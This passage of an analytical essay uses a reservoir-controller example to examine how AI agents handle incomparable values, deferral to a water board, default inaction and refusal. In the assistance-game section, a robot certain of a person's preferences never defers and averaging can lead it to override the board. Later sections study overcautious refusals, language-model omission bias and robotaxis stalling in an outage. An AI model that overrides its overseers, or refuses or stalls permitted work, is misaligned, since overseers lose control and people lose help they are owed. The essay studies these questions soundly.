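One way to avoid this is to decide by a single value. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) describe a university choosing between two job candidates, one with the better research record and the other with the better teaching ratings. If research and teaching have no common scale, they argue, the selectors must base their decision on one of the two. A controller that did this would choose Q to benefit the river or P to benefit the farms, without having to set how many points of one value are worth a point of the other. But it would still have to choose which value to use, and its values don't determine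 that choice.

A defender of second criteria can reply that the extra precision belongs to the decision and not to the values. Gilboa and colleagues keep the incomplete ranking separate from the completed one for this reason, and it stays incomplete after the agent acts on the completed one. The controller can therefore choose K out of caution without claiming that K is better than P. This reply holds as long as nobody later mistakes the completed ranking for the values of the controller or the people it works for.

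### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects arbitrary picking in hard choices. As Wang explains her view, an agent's reasons "run out" when the values behind them are in the same neighborhood but have no precise rate of exchange. Chang calls this relation between the options parity, and holds that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. On her view, even tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona would be somewhat wrong. Chang says the agent can instead commit itself to one of the options, which gives it a new reason to take that option.

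A controller that committed itself to the river would take Q because it now stands for the river. When an agent follows precedent, by contrast, the first pick is arbitrary and only later choices have a reason. One could object that an agent able to create a reason for Q could equally create one for P, so nothing guides the commitment. For Chang, though, commitments count only once the other reasons have run out, so they can't justify N, which is worse than P for both the river and the farms. Within that limit the agent is free, and Chang sees this freedom as part of how people make themselves who they are.

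That idea suits personal decisions best. Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "opting" for decisions that a person knows to be irrevocable and likely to change their own beliefs and values, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved. The person later measures how their life has gone against the option they rejected. Ullmann-Margalit sets aside decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's sentence. The controller's decision is of this kind. It affects the people who depend on the river and the canal, and they may not want the controller to remake its own values on their behalf.

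### Can an AI agent resolve a hard choice?

Chang's account requires an agent that can commit itself, and Wang argues that current AI agents lack a closely related ability, that of resolving hard choices. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice when deliberation gives it a preference it previously lacked, without its learning new facts. Picking doesn't count, because the agent still has no preference afterwards. People can resolve hard choices because they can reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities. Wang holds that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only under higher-level learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. An AI agent that recognized a hard choice could therefore randomize or apply fixed weights, but it couldn't resolve the choice.

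Suppose the controller starts by considering every weight on river life from 0 to 1. It reviews the arguments, learns nothing new about the water, and then considers only weights below 0.4. P now beats both K and Q on every remaining weight, so the controller has a preference it lacked before. Wang would presumably reply that if its designers wrote the procedure for narrowing the weights, the controller has only applied a second criterion. But a similar problem arises for Sartre's student. If his deliberation brought out something already in his values, then his values had not really left the choice open. Otherwise, we need to know how the new preference differs from a pick he later endorsed. Wang answers that people change their ends without being subject to the purposes of any higher being. That may be a real difference in autonomy, but it concerns who designed the process, not whether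 the process produced a preference.

The argument is also stronger for some systems than for others. It fits a planner that maximizes a fixed reward function. Wang treats language models separately, including those that take actions directly, arguing that they play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text and don't weigh real options. But if such a model operated the gate, the water would still move. The model might also write out its reasons for favoring the farms and act on them for the rest of the season. Whether that would amount to a changed objective is an open question, even if the model works by predicting text.

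How much the missing ability matters depends on the task. P has the same effect on the river whether the controller resolved on it or picked it at random, and the precedent rule can keep later decisions consistent. Wang wants agents to have the ability mainly for the sake of accountability, because randomizing cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. Wang admits that this matters only if AI agents can be accountable at all, which most philosophers doubt. The people who decided to use a lottery and what to include in it remain responsible either way. Wang also notes that machines that can revise their own objectives might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours and be harder to interpret.

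### One pick and a million picks

A person who picks P once has made one arbitrary decision. If a thousand identical reservoirs use the same controller and it always picks P, a thousand rivers score 3. No single pick was a mistake, but together the picks form a policy that can be compared with others. Taking P at half the reservoirs and Q at the other half gives average scores of 6 and 6, while keeping the present release, K, everywhere gives 5 and 5. Judged by these averages, the split dominates K, and unlike the coin toss it doesn't rely on chance. As with the coin toss, someone who thinks that a thriving river can't make up for a ruined one elsewhere will reject the averages.

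Always picking the same way also puts the burden on the same people. Wang describes a self-driving car that selects a path at every time step by minimizing a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible way to share out risk. Suppose they slightly favor the passengers' progress over the space left for cyclists. Each choice might be permissible on its own, but over millions of trips cyclists would always bear the extra risk. A lottery at each step would spread the risk more evenly but would make the cars harder for everyone else to predict.

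The permissive view can accommodate this by applying the test of dominance to policies as well as to single choices. Wang cites a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of versions of the rules for offering livers to American transplant patients. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and the distances that organs had to travel, which showed which versions were dominated by others. Among the rest, any gain on one measure meant a loss on another, and the researchers left the choice between them to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a version, the software uses it to rank the patients for each liver and has no choice left to make.

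## The case for deferring the choice

The case for deferral extends the division of labor in the transplant study to any assistant that works for someone else. Such an assistant usually has an incomplete picture of that person's values, even though the values themselves may be complete. The reservoir controller can't rank the scheduled closure against the timed releases, but the water board it works for might rank them at once. If the controller picks the closure when the board wanted the releases, it has made a mistake that one question would have prevented. The board also has to answer to the farmers and the river's defenders, which is a reason to ask it even when the controller could guess the reply.

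### The assistance game

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. It has found a new option, x, that might improve on the current course of action, o. The robot can act by carrying out x, do nothing and keep o, or defer to the person, who then either lets it carry out x or switches it off and keeps o.

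Suppose first that the person has a single value function, u, and never errs. The three moves are then worth

act: E[u(x)]; do nothing: E[u(o)]; defer: E[max(u(x), u(o))],

where E averages over the robot's beliefs about u. Deferring is worth at least as much as either of the other moves, because the average of the larger of two numbers can't be below the larger of their averages. For example, suppose the controller thinks that, by the board's standards, a new schedule is equally likely to be 4 points better or 3 points worse than the present release. Acting gains 0.5 on average and doing nothing gains 0. If the controller defers, the board approves the schedule only when it is better, for an average gain of 2.

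If the board gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 2 − 3.5e, which is still more than acting as long as e is below about 43%. But if the controller were certain that the schedule was 4 points better, acting would gain 4 and deferring only 4(1 − e), so any chance of error would make acting better. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of a person's preferences never does best by deferring to them if they sometimes err. Deferring to such a person is best only if the robot is uncertain enough for the person's knowledge to outweigh the errors. In their 1,000 simulations, where the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

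### Forced answers look like mistakes

The argument so far assumes the person can rank the options. Benavoli and colleagues next consider someone who has two value functions and must answer anyway. They suppose this person settles each comparison by weighting the two functions, and that the weight varies a little between occasions.

Take a board member whose weight on river life averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Q beats P by 6 points for the river and loses by 6 for the farms, so at weight w its lead is 6w − 6(1 − w), or 12w − 6. That lead averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, the member picks Q about 69% of the time, and someone who asked twice would get two different answers about 43% of the time. Yet the member always picks P over N, the option of sending no command, because P dominates it. In general, the probability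 of choosing x over y is approximately

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads on the two value functions, t is the average weight on the first, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A robot that assumes a single value function would treat these reversals as random errors. A controller certain that the board's true weight was 0.55 would value Q at 6.3 and P at 5.7. It would expect only about 6.1 from asking, because the answer would be P three times in ten. By its own estimate, it would do better to impose Q than to defer, even though the board member has made no mistake. A controller unsure of the weight might still ask, but the apparent errors would make the answer less valuable to it. This matters in practice because developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers,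 and those people usually can't say that two answers are incomparable.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report incomparability and giving the robot a vector of payoffs, one for each value function, instead of a single number. Acting yields x's scores, and doing nothing yields o's. They assume that the person follows the inertia rule, so deferring yields x's scores if x dominates o and o's scores otherwise. They find that if the person makes no errors, neither acting nor doing nothing dominates deferring.

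This result is weaker than the previous one, in which deferring was the best move. Suppose K, the present release, is in place and the controller proposes P. Acting yields 3 for the river and 9 for the farms, while doing nothing yields 5 for each. Deferring also yields 5 for each, because P doesn't dominate K and the board would turn it down. Neither acting nor deferring dominates the other, so the controller may ask, but dominance gives it no more reason to ask than to act. Benavoli and colleagues say that when the moves are incomparable, the robot remains undecided and takes no action, which in their game leaves the status quo in place. Their model therefore relies on a default twice, once to settle the person's choice and once to settle the robot's.

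Averaging can also give the controller a reason not to ask. Suppose it thinks a proposal would either raise the river's score by 5 points and lower the farms' by 1, or raise the farms' score by 5 and lower the river's by 1, with equal odds. The board would refuse the proposal in both cases, so deferring would leave both scores unchanged. Acting has an expected gain of 2 on each score, so it appears to dominate deferring. To avoid overriding the board this way, the controller would have to compare its moves separately under each version of the board's values it considers possible, instead of averaging first.

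### What people do when they can decline to choose

If forced answers produce reversals, people should be more consistent when they are free not to answer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this at the University of St Andrews with five headsets that had similar prices but different features. Subjects saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every set, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". Each subject then made a final choice from one set drawn at random, and one subject in four received the headset they chose. Putting off a choice cost £1 in the first of two experiments and 50p in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. The analysis covered 282 people. Most of those excluded had failed a quiz on the instructions or had paid to put off choosing when only one headset was offered.

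Of the 154 people free to defer, 35% did so at least once. Of the same 154, 71% never contradicted themselves in the choices they did make, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose every time (p = .018). The difference came from people who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. In the most indecisive third, 78% of those free to defer were consistent, compared with 47% of those forced to choose. In the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%.

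However, people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of randomly generated choices that would have passed the same test. The corrected scores were 0.61 with deferral and 0.57 without it, so most of the 14-point gap disappears. People who were forced to choose also became more consistent with practice. A further experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency. The case that forcing people to choose makes them inconsistent is therefore strongest for indecisive people.

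It is also unclear why people deferred. In the first experiment they could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid to learn more about them. In the second they learned nothing new by waiting and deferred about as often, but waiting cost less than in the first.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 501 online participants to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each person made the same 50 comparisons twice. In one round they had to choose a gamble, and in the other they could also answer that they ranked the two exactly the same or didn't know how they ranked them. To pay people for the round with the extra answers, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers and paid out a gamble chosen on that basis. They ignored every "don't know",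 so nobody had to rank every pair to get paid.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only 2–3% of comparisons. Forced choices were intransitive 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for unforced choices counting only strict preferences and 3.6% counting ties as well, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether ties count. Uncertainty about the odds explained little of the incompleteness. When the researchers told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. Their indecision seems to have come from an unsettled attitude to risk, which more information about the odds would not have resolved.

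The figure of 2–3% may be too low. Participants reversed 15% of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free to decline. They may have had gaps in their preferences without noticing them, or their choices may vary at random, and the experiment doesn't show which. The gambles were also simple and paid only in money. When the researchers hid some of the payoffs and made others complicated, 76% of a new group said at least once that they didn't know. Neither experiment posed a conflict like the one between a river and farms, where one might expect more incomparability.

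People may also fail to single out an option because several are tied, not because they are incomparable. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many gift cards as they liked from each set offered. The choices of 100 of them fitted a complete ranking fairly well, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. An assistant that treated these ties as hard choices would ask unnecessary questions, since the person would be equally satisfied with any of the tied options.

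### Knowing when to ask

An assistant can return hard choices to a person only if it recognizes them. Wang argues that current AI agents designed as optimizers can't recognize them, and calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights ranks or ties every pair of options, so it never finds two incomparable. A list of undominated options doesn't show which of them are incomparable. A measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't show this either, because a tie or ordinary uncertainty can also make the probabilities even. Data on human choices also don't show which options were incomparable. A person who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought, and the booking looks the same in each case.

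Wang sketches a solution that uses an ensemble of reward models, each weighting the objectives in a slightly different but permissible way. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard, and the agent can pass it to a person. Suppose the controller has three models, with weights on river life of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

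| Option | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, scheduled closure | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Q, timed releases | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| N, no command | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The models rank P and Q differently, so the controller asks the board. Their rankings would still differ if P were 0.2 points better at every weight, as they should when options are incomparable. All three models rank P above N, so the controller needn't ask about N. Wang proposes the ensemble without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The ensemble's results also depend on the range of weights. With weights from 0.40 to 0.49, every model would rank P first and the controller would never ask the board. Whoever sets the range decides how often the board is consulted, so the range may be the first thing to ask the board about.

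Machines can also learn about incomparability from people who can report it. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two value functions who could select more than one option from a set. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that preserve the options' order. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. But in Nielsen and Rigotti's gamble experiment, over 90% of people asked to compare a gamble with itself ranked the two the same, and payoffs were much less similar in the pairs people couldn't rank than in the pairs they called equal. People therefore seem able to tell incomparable options from equal ones when they notice the difference, though the reversals suggest that they may often not notice it.

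### The price of asking and the wait for an answer

Some agents face hard choices too often, or too suddenly, for a person to review them. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to the driver would defeat its own purpose and create serious hazards. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, health care and military uses. The controller has this problem if it adjusts the gate every hour and the board meets once a month. It can still ask the board for a rule to follow all season, but it can't ask for a decision on each adjustment.

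When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, a robot that is certain of the person's values never asks, even if the person never errs. An uncertain robot asks only if it expects to gain more from asking than it loses to the penalty. In the earlier example, asking an unerring board was worth 2 and acting was worth 0.5, so the controller should ask if the penalty is less than 1.5. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control not to penalize the robot for sending messages. Following that advice removes the penalties people impose, but not the losses caused by delay.

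Deferring is therefore also an option, and the controller has to compare its consequences with those of acting. But deferring has no fixed place in the ranking. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, describes a person who chooses something only if it is better than everything else on offer. This person prefers w to x and y but can't compare w with z. They take w when offered w, x and y, but take nothing when offered w and z. If "take nothing" were an ordinary option, it would seem to rank below w in the first case and above it in the second, although the person's preferences haven't changed. The controller likewise can't give waiting a fixed score, because the value of waiting depends on the other options and on what happens in the meantime.

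Deferring a choice still leads to some outcome in the meantime. Gerasimou gives the example of a consumer who can't decide between two insurance policies and so remains uninsured, without having judged that being uninsured was better. The controller, too, must do something with the gate until the board meets. It could keep the present release. Sending no command isn't a harmless way to wait, because it would shut the gate. The controller could also try to keep both P and Q available until the meeting, but this may not be possible because the lake is rising. A rule that tells the controller to defer therefore has to include a default for the interval, and another in case no answer comes.

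The board may also be unable to rank the options. The models in Wang's ensemble may disagree because the controller doesn't know how much weight the board gives river life, or because the board has no such weight. Asking the board reveals a preference only in the first case. Suppose a month's delay lowers each score by half a point, so that P falls to 2.5 and 8.5 and Q to 8.5 and 2.5. If the board clearly favors Q, avoiding P may be worth the delay. If the board has no preference and tosses a coin, both expected scores are 5.5, whereas they would have been 6 if the controller had tossed a coin a month earlier.

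There are still reasons to ask a board that has no preference yet. Its members may form one by deliberating, which Wang doubts current AI agents can do, and they can defend the decision to the people it affects. These reasons hold only if the board decides. If it adjourns without an answer, the controller still has to choose among K, P and Q, and has a month less to do it.

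## The case for doing nothing, and whether inaction is neutral

If the water board adjourns without an answer, the controller could send no command (option N). At this reservoir, that would be a bad choice because P, the scheduled closure, dominates N. One argument for doing nothing is that an agent that doesn't know what is best should at least not interfere. Designers usually have to choose a default before they know every situation the agent will meet, so one bad case doesn't settle whether the null action is a good general rule.

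People who favor doing nothing by default argue that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that waiting often keeps options open. They also argue that the world as the agent finds it may already reflect much of what people want. And an agent that does nothing can't break a duty not to act, so it can usually refrain when such duties conflict.

Many of them also consider inaction neutral, which can mean that it leaves things as they are or that it needs no justification. Whether it leaves things as they are depends on the setting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Inaction has consequences in both cases, and the agent's value functions score them like those of any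 other action. The null action can therefore dominate another option, be incomparable with it or, like N, rank below it. Whether inaction needs less justification than an action with the same scores is a moral question.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others than to let the five die because no organs are available. Philosophers disagree about why, and some reject the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, but an agent could build that distinction into its values by giving extra weight to the harm it causes.

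Suppose the controller measures harm from the present release, where the river scores 5. P lowers that score by 2 points and N lowers it by 3. If harm the controller causes by a command counts k times as much as harm it allows, P's score for the river becomes 5 − 2k, while N's stays at 2. P is better for the river only while k is below 1.5. If k is higher, N is better for the river but P is still better for the farms, by 9 to 8, so the two are incomparable. A strong enough distinction between causing and allowing harm can therefore keep the null action from being a plain mistake. It doesn't make N better than P, and the controller could still choose K, the present release, which does no harm by this measure.

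This calculation also assumes that the controller merely allows the gate to close, which is doubtful because the controller's own signal was holding it open. If a driver takes both hands off the wheel and the car crashes, we say that the driver caused the crash. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a person, so doing nothing is dangerous from the agent's first moment of control. The distinction between causing and allowing supports inaction much less for an agent already in control than for a bystander.

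### Omission bias in people and language models

Psychologists call it "omission bias" when people prefer a harm that results from inaction to a smaller harm that results from action. It is hard to measure separately from status quo bias, because in most experiments people keep the status quo by doing nothing. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) defines the status quo alternative as doing nothing or sticking with an earlier decision. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) mentions a suggestion that omission bias explains some results that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. The reservoir example separates the two biases, because K keeps the present course but requires a signal, while N requires no signal but changes a great deal.

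Language models seem to have a stronger omission bias than people do. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of harms and benefits, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the people. A preregistered second study with 490 people found the same difference. In further tests with more naturalistic dilemmas, the models again had a strong omission bias and the human participants did not, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

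The second study also found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A model might answer no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?", so neither answer is good evidence of whether it favors acting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up. This suggests that a convincing test of omission bias should vary the labels, order and wording of the options and check whether the preference for inaction persists, though their criticism wasn't aimed at omission bias in particular. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may behave differently.

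If the bias is real, a language model operating the gate might favor N over P merely because N requires no command. Such a model might also give the same slanted advice to everyone who asked it whether to intervene.

### Keeping options open

Suppose a city can't decide between preserving a historic building and putting a hospital on its site. The city can leave the building standing and still build the hospital next year, but it can't bring the building back after demolishing it. Since the city may learn more or settle its priorities, it has a reason to wait. Even someone who sees no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it can accept this reason, because it depends only on one option being harder to reverse than the other.

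Waiting loses this advantage when things get worse on their own. If the roof leaks, a few winters of neglect can destroy the building with no hospital to replace it. A deadline has a similar effect. If the money for the hospital is only available until June, waiting until July amounts to deciding against it.

Suppose the fish below the reservoir's gate will die after four days of low water, and the board meets in ten days. If the controller sends no command until then, Q, the plan of timed releases, will no longer be worth 9 to the river, because much of what it was meant to save will be gone. Continuing the present release would keep the fish alive, but the controller would have to keep sending its signal. An agent that wants to keep its options open should therefore work out what would still be possible after each available move, including the null action.

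### The world as people left it

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy corridor, for example, suggests that people have carefully walked around it. As Lindner and colleagues explain the argument, a designer can fairly easily state a robot's task, but can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Discouraging large changes is a rough substitute for that list.

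This is a good reason for a newcomer to be careful in a room that other people use. It is weaker for things nobody arranged, such as a drought, or things people arranged for conditions that have since changed. Some arrangements also suited only the people with the power to make them. If farmers controlled the reservoir for fifty years, the current release may reflect what farmers wanted.

The influence can also run the other way, with people coming to want what they have. Bostrom and Ord recount a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their own combination and 5.7% preferred the other group's. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred their own and 5.8% the other's. If an agent inferred people's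 values from the service they had, most people in each group would agree with its inference, but they might have agreed just as much if the groups' service had been swapped from the start.

Even where the world reflects what people want, that is a reason to preserve it, and preserving it may take a good deal of action. A robot can preserve a room by standing still, but the river drains if its controller does nothing. Mandler argues that inertia protects an agent that keeps what it has, which doesn't support a null action that gives up what the agent has.

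### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a way to check whether a preference for the status quo rests on good reasons. They consider a safe and affordable method of raising human intelligence, which many people expect to have bad consequences overall. Most of these people would also say that lowering intelligence would not be better, which implies that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few of the values a quantity could take are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who reject both changes should explain why, and that if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

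"The Reversal Test" discusses four possible reasons for keeping a quantity at its current value. Evolution may have brought the quantity to a good value, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. The change may be more trouble than it is worth, which could be why the United States shouldn't adopt the metric system. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or the benefits may go only to people who wouldn't otherwise exist, and on some moral views such benefits are no reason to create those people. Uncertainty alone isn't one of the four reasons, because the results could also be better than expected.

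Shah's argument resembles the explanation from evolution, except that people did the adjusting instead of natural selection. Bostrom and Ord's doubts about the evolutionary explanation also apply here. Conditions may have changed since the adjustment. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but it harms people who can buy candy anywhere. The process may never have found the best value. It may also have served the wrong goal, since evolution favors reproduction over happiness, and past keepers of a reservoir may have favored farms over fish.

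The test has less force, however, against an agent with incomplete values, because it applies to someone who thinks that both changes would be worse. The controller can decline both to increase and to reduce the river's water without thinking that either change would be worse. Compared with K, Q gains 4 points for the river and loses 2 for the farms, while P gains 4 for the farms and loses 2 for the river. Neither option dominates K, so the controller can keep K without believing that the present release is a local optimum.

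Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, bears more directly on inaction. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A new gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and it seems clear that people should use it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody intervenes, everyone will become more intelligent than before. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. But once the poison is gone, people will be as intelligent as if they had used the therapy without ever being poisoned, so there is a strong case that using it would have been good even then.

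The example relies on two meanings of "status quo". People first act to preserve the present level of intelligence, then let it rise because that is what happens if nobody intervenes. The controller's options L and N differ in the same way, since L holds the lake at today's level and N lets the gate operate without intervention. A consistent defender of the null action could avoid Bostrom and Ord's conclusion by refusing the therapy at the start, but few people would refuse a safe remedy and accept brain damage for everyone.

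Opposing a change in both directions is sometimes reasonable, as Bostrom and Ord accept. If everyone were four inches taller, today's clothes, buildings and vehicles would fit badly, with no obvious benefit to make up for it. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a way to answer it.

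Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, goes further and argues that some status quo bias, a bias toward valuable things that already exist, can be fully rational. Critics usually assume that a thing's mere existence is no reason to favor it. Nebel also uses this bias to make sense of parts of everyday morality. If Nebel is right, the controller could have a reason to protect an old salmon run that it wouldn't have to create an equally good new one. But protecting the run would require keeping water flowing, so this would be a reason against the null action.

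### Refusing when duties conflict

An agent can obey any number of prohibitions on its own acts by not acting, but duties to bring things about can conflict so that it can't fulfill them all. For example, someone who has promised to stay out of two buildings can keep both promises by staying home, while someone who has promised to be in two places at noon will break a promise whatever they do.

For an AI assistant, the action closest to the null action is refusing a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, mostly asks Claude to weigh many considerations together, but it also prohibits some actions outright. As long as each prohibition concerns only the model's own acts, Claude can comply with all of them at once by refusing, whatever the request. Refusal is therefore a useful last resort, because Claude never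 has to choose which prohibition to break.

Refusing may still be a poor choice by other standards. Anthropic also wants Claude to identify the best possible action in situations that rules fail to anticipate, and a refusal will often fall short of that. For example, if an assistant refuses to say whether two medicines are safe to take together, the person asking may take a dangerous combination or skip a dose they needed. This harm is hard to trace because the record contains only a polite refusal, whereas anyone could read a wrong answer and complain about it. A company that judged its models by such complaints would underestimate the harm refusals cause.

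Inaction can do more harm once an assistant has started a task. If an AI agent begins to doubt its instructions after moving half of a hospital's records to a new server, stopping at once may leave both servers unusable. A person whose question goes unanswered can usually ask elsewhere, but the hospital needs the agent to finish the move or undo it.

Inaction may also fail to satisfy a prohibition written in terms of outcomes. The controller can obey "never order the gate to close" by sending no command, but that would violate "never let the river's score fall below 3", because N leaves the river at 2.

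### Some default is unavoidable

Employers who offer a retirement plan face a version of the controller's problem, because some employees never return the enrollment form. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) cites a study in which initial enrollment rose from 49% to 86% when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. Sunstein and Thaler point out that no law of nature sets savings at zero for people who don't choose. The employer has to pick a rule for them, and whichever rule it picks will affect what employees do.

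Car insurance is a similar case. New Jersey's standard policy was cheaper and gave drivers no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's cost more and included a full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch, but only about 20% of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right, while 75% of Pennsylvanians kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think the two populations wanted different things. They also quote the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed on car accidents. A state that leaves a loss with the victim gives the person who caused the accident a right not to pay, even though it may seem to be doing nothing, and it will stop the victim's friends from taking the money by force.

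Sunstein and Thaler argue that requiring everyone to choose, instead of setting a default, is itself a policy, and an unwelcome one for people who would rather not choose. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, adds that people sometimes leave the box on a paper form blank, so the office still needs a rule for blank forms. The water board's silence leaves the controller with the same problem.

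Lichtenberg also discusses Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's objection that deliberately shaping people's choices imposes one person's will on another, while unplanned influences do not. If so, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse the deliberate kind. Lichtenberg doubts that influence short of coercion always imposes anyone's will, and argues that ruling out all deliberate influence lets nature take its "bossy and often undesirable course". An essay in Cato Unbound objects instead that people tend to accept a question as it is put to them, and that Sunstein and Thaler exploit this by presenting paternalism as inevitable.

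Both complaints have some force against the word "paternalism". A planner could choose a default by lot, or to save on printing, without trying to improve anyone's life, but it doesn't follow that the planner could do without a default. In a later reply to critics, Sunstein makes this point without using the word, arguing that people always exercise their agency within some arrangement of choices. Hausman and Welch's distinction also does little to support inaction. Nobody may have intended the gate to drift shut when the signal stops, but once the designers know that it does, leaving it that way is their decision.

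### Cars that stop when they are unsure

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

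Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, as a precaution, and reports that they worked well in smaller outages. They might fail in a large one because requests can arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, the cars wait very little. If fifteen arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for half an hour. A rule that delays each car by a few seconds on an ordinary day can block streets across a city when the same event makes every car request confirmation at once.

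Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that this is hard to manage if the system treats each car as independent. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

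For a single car that can't tell whether an intersection is clear, stopping may well be the best choice, because it avoids a possible collision and delays the passenger only briefly. But a stopped car also blocks a lane and delays the people behind it. Waymo doesn't report how many cars got stuck or for how long, so we can't tell from its account whether stopping did more harm than good overall. The 7,000 crossings do show that the cars could often get through without stopping for long.

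Waymo's response suggests that it no longer regarded stopping in place as the safe choice. It suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Mission Local (2025) reported that they were on the roads again by Sunday afternoon. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces hesitations, but a car that is still unsure, or can't reach anyone, will need a default action while it waits.

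### How to tell whether inaction is a good default

Designers can test inaction as a default by switching the agent off, in a simulation if necessary, and watching what happens. They should score the results with every admissible value function and compare them with the results of the other options. If some option dominates inaction, as P dominates N, then inaction is a bad default in that situation. They should also repeat the trial with longer waits, since a car can safely stand at an intersection for ten seconds but perhaps not for ten minutes. For a fleet, they need to test many copies together during an event that would make all of them hesitate.

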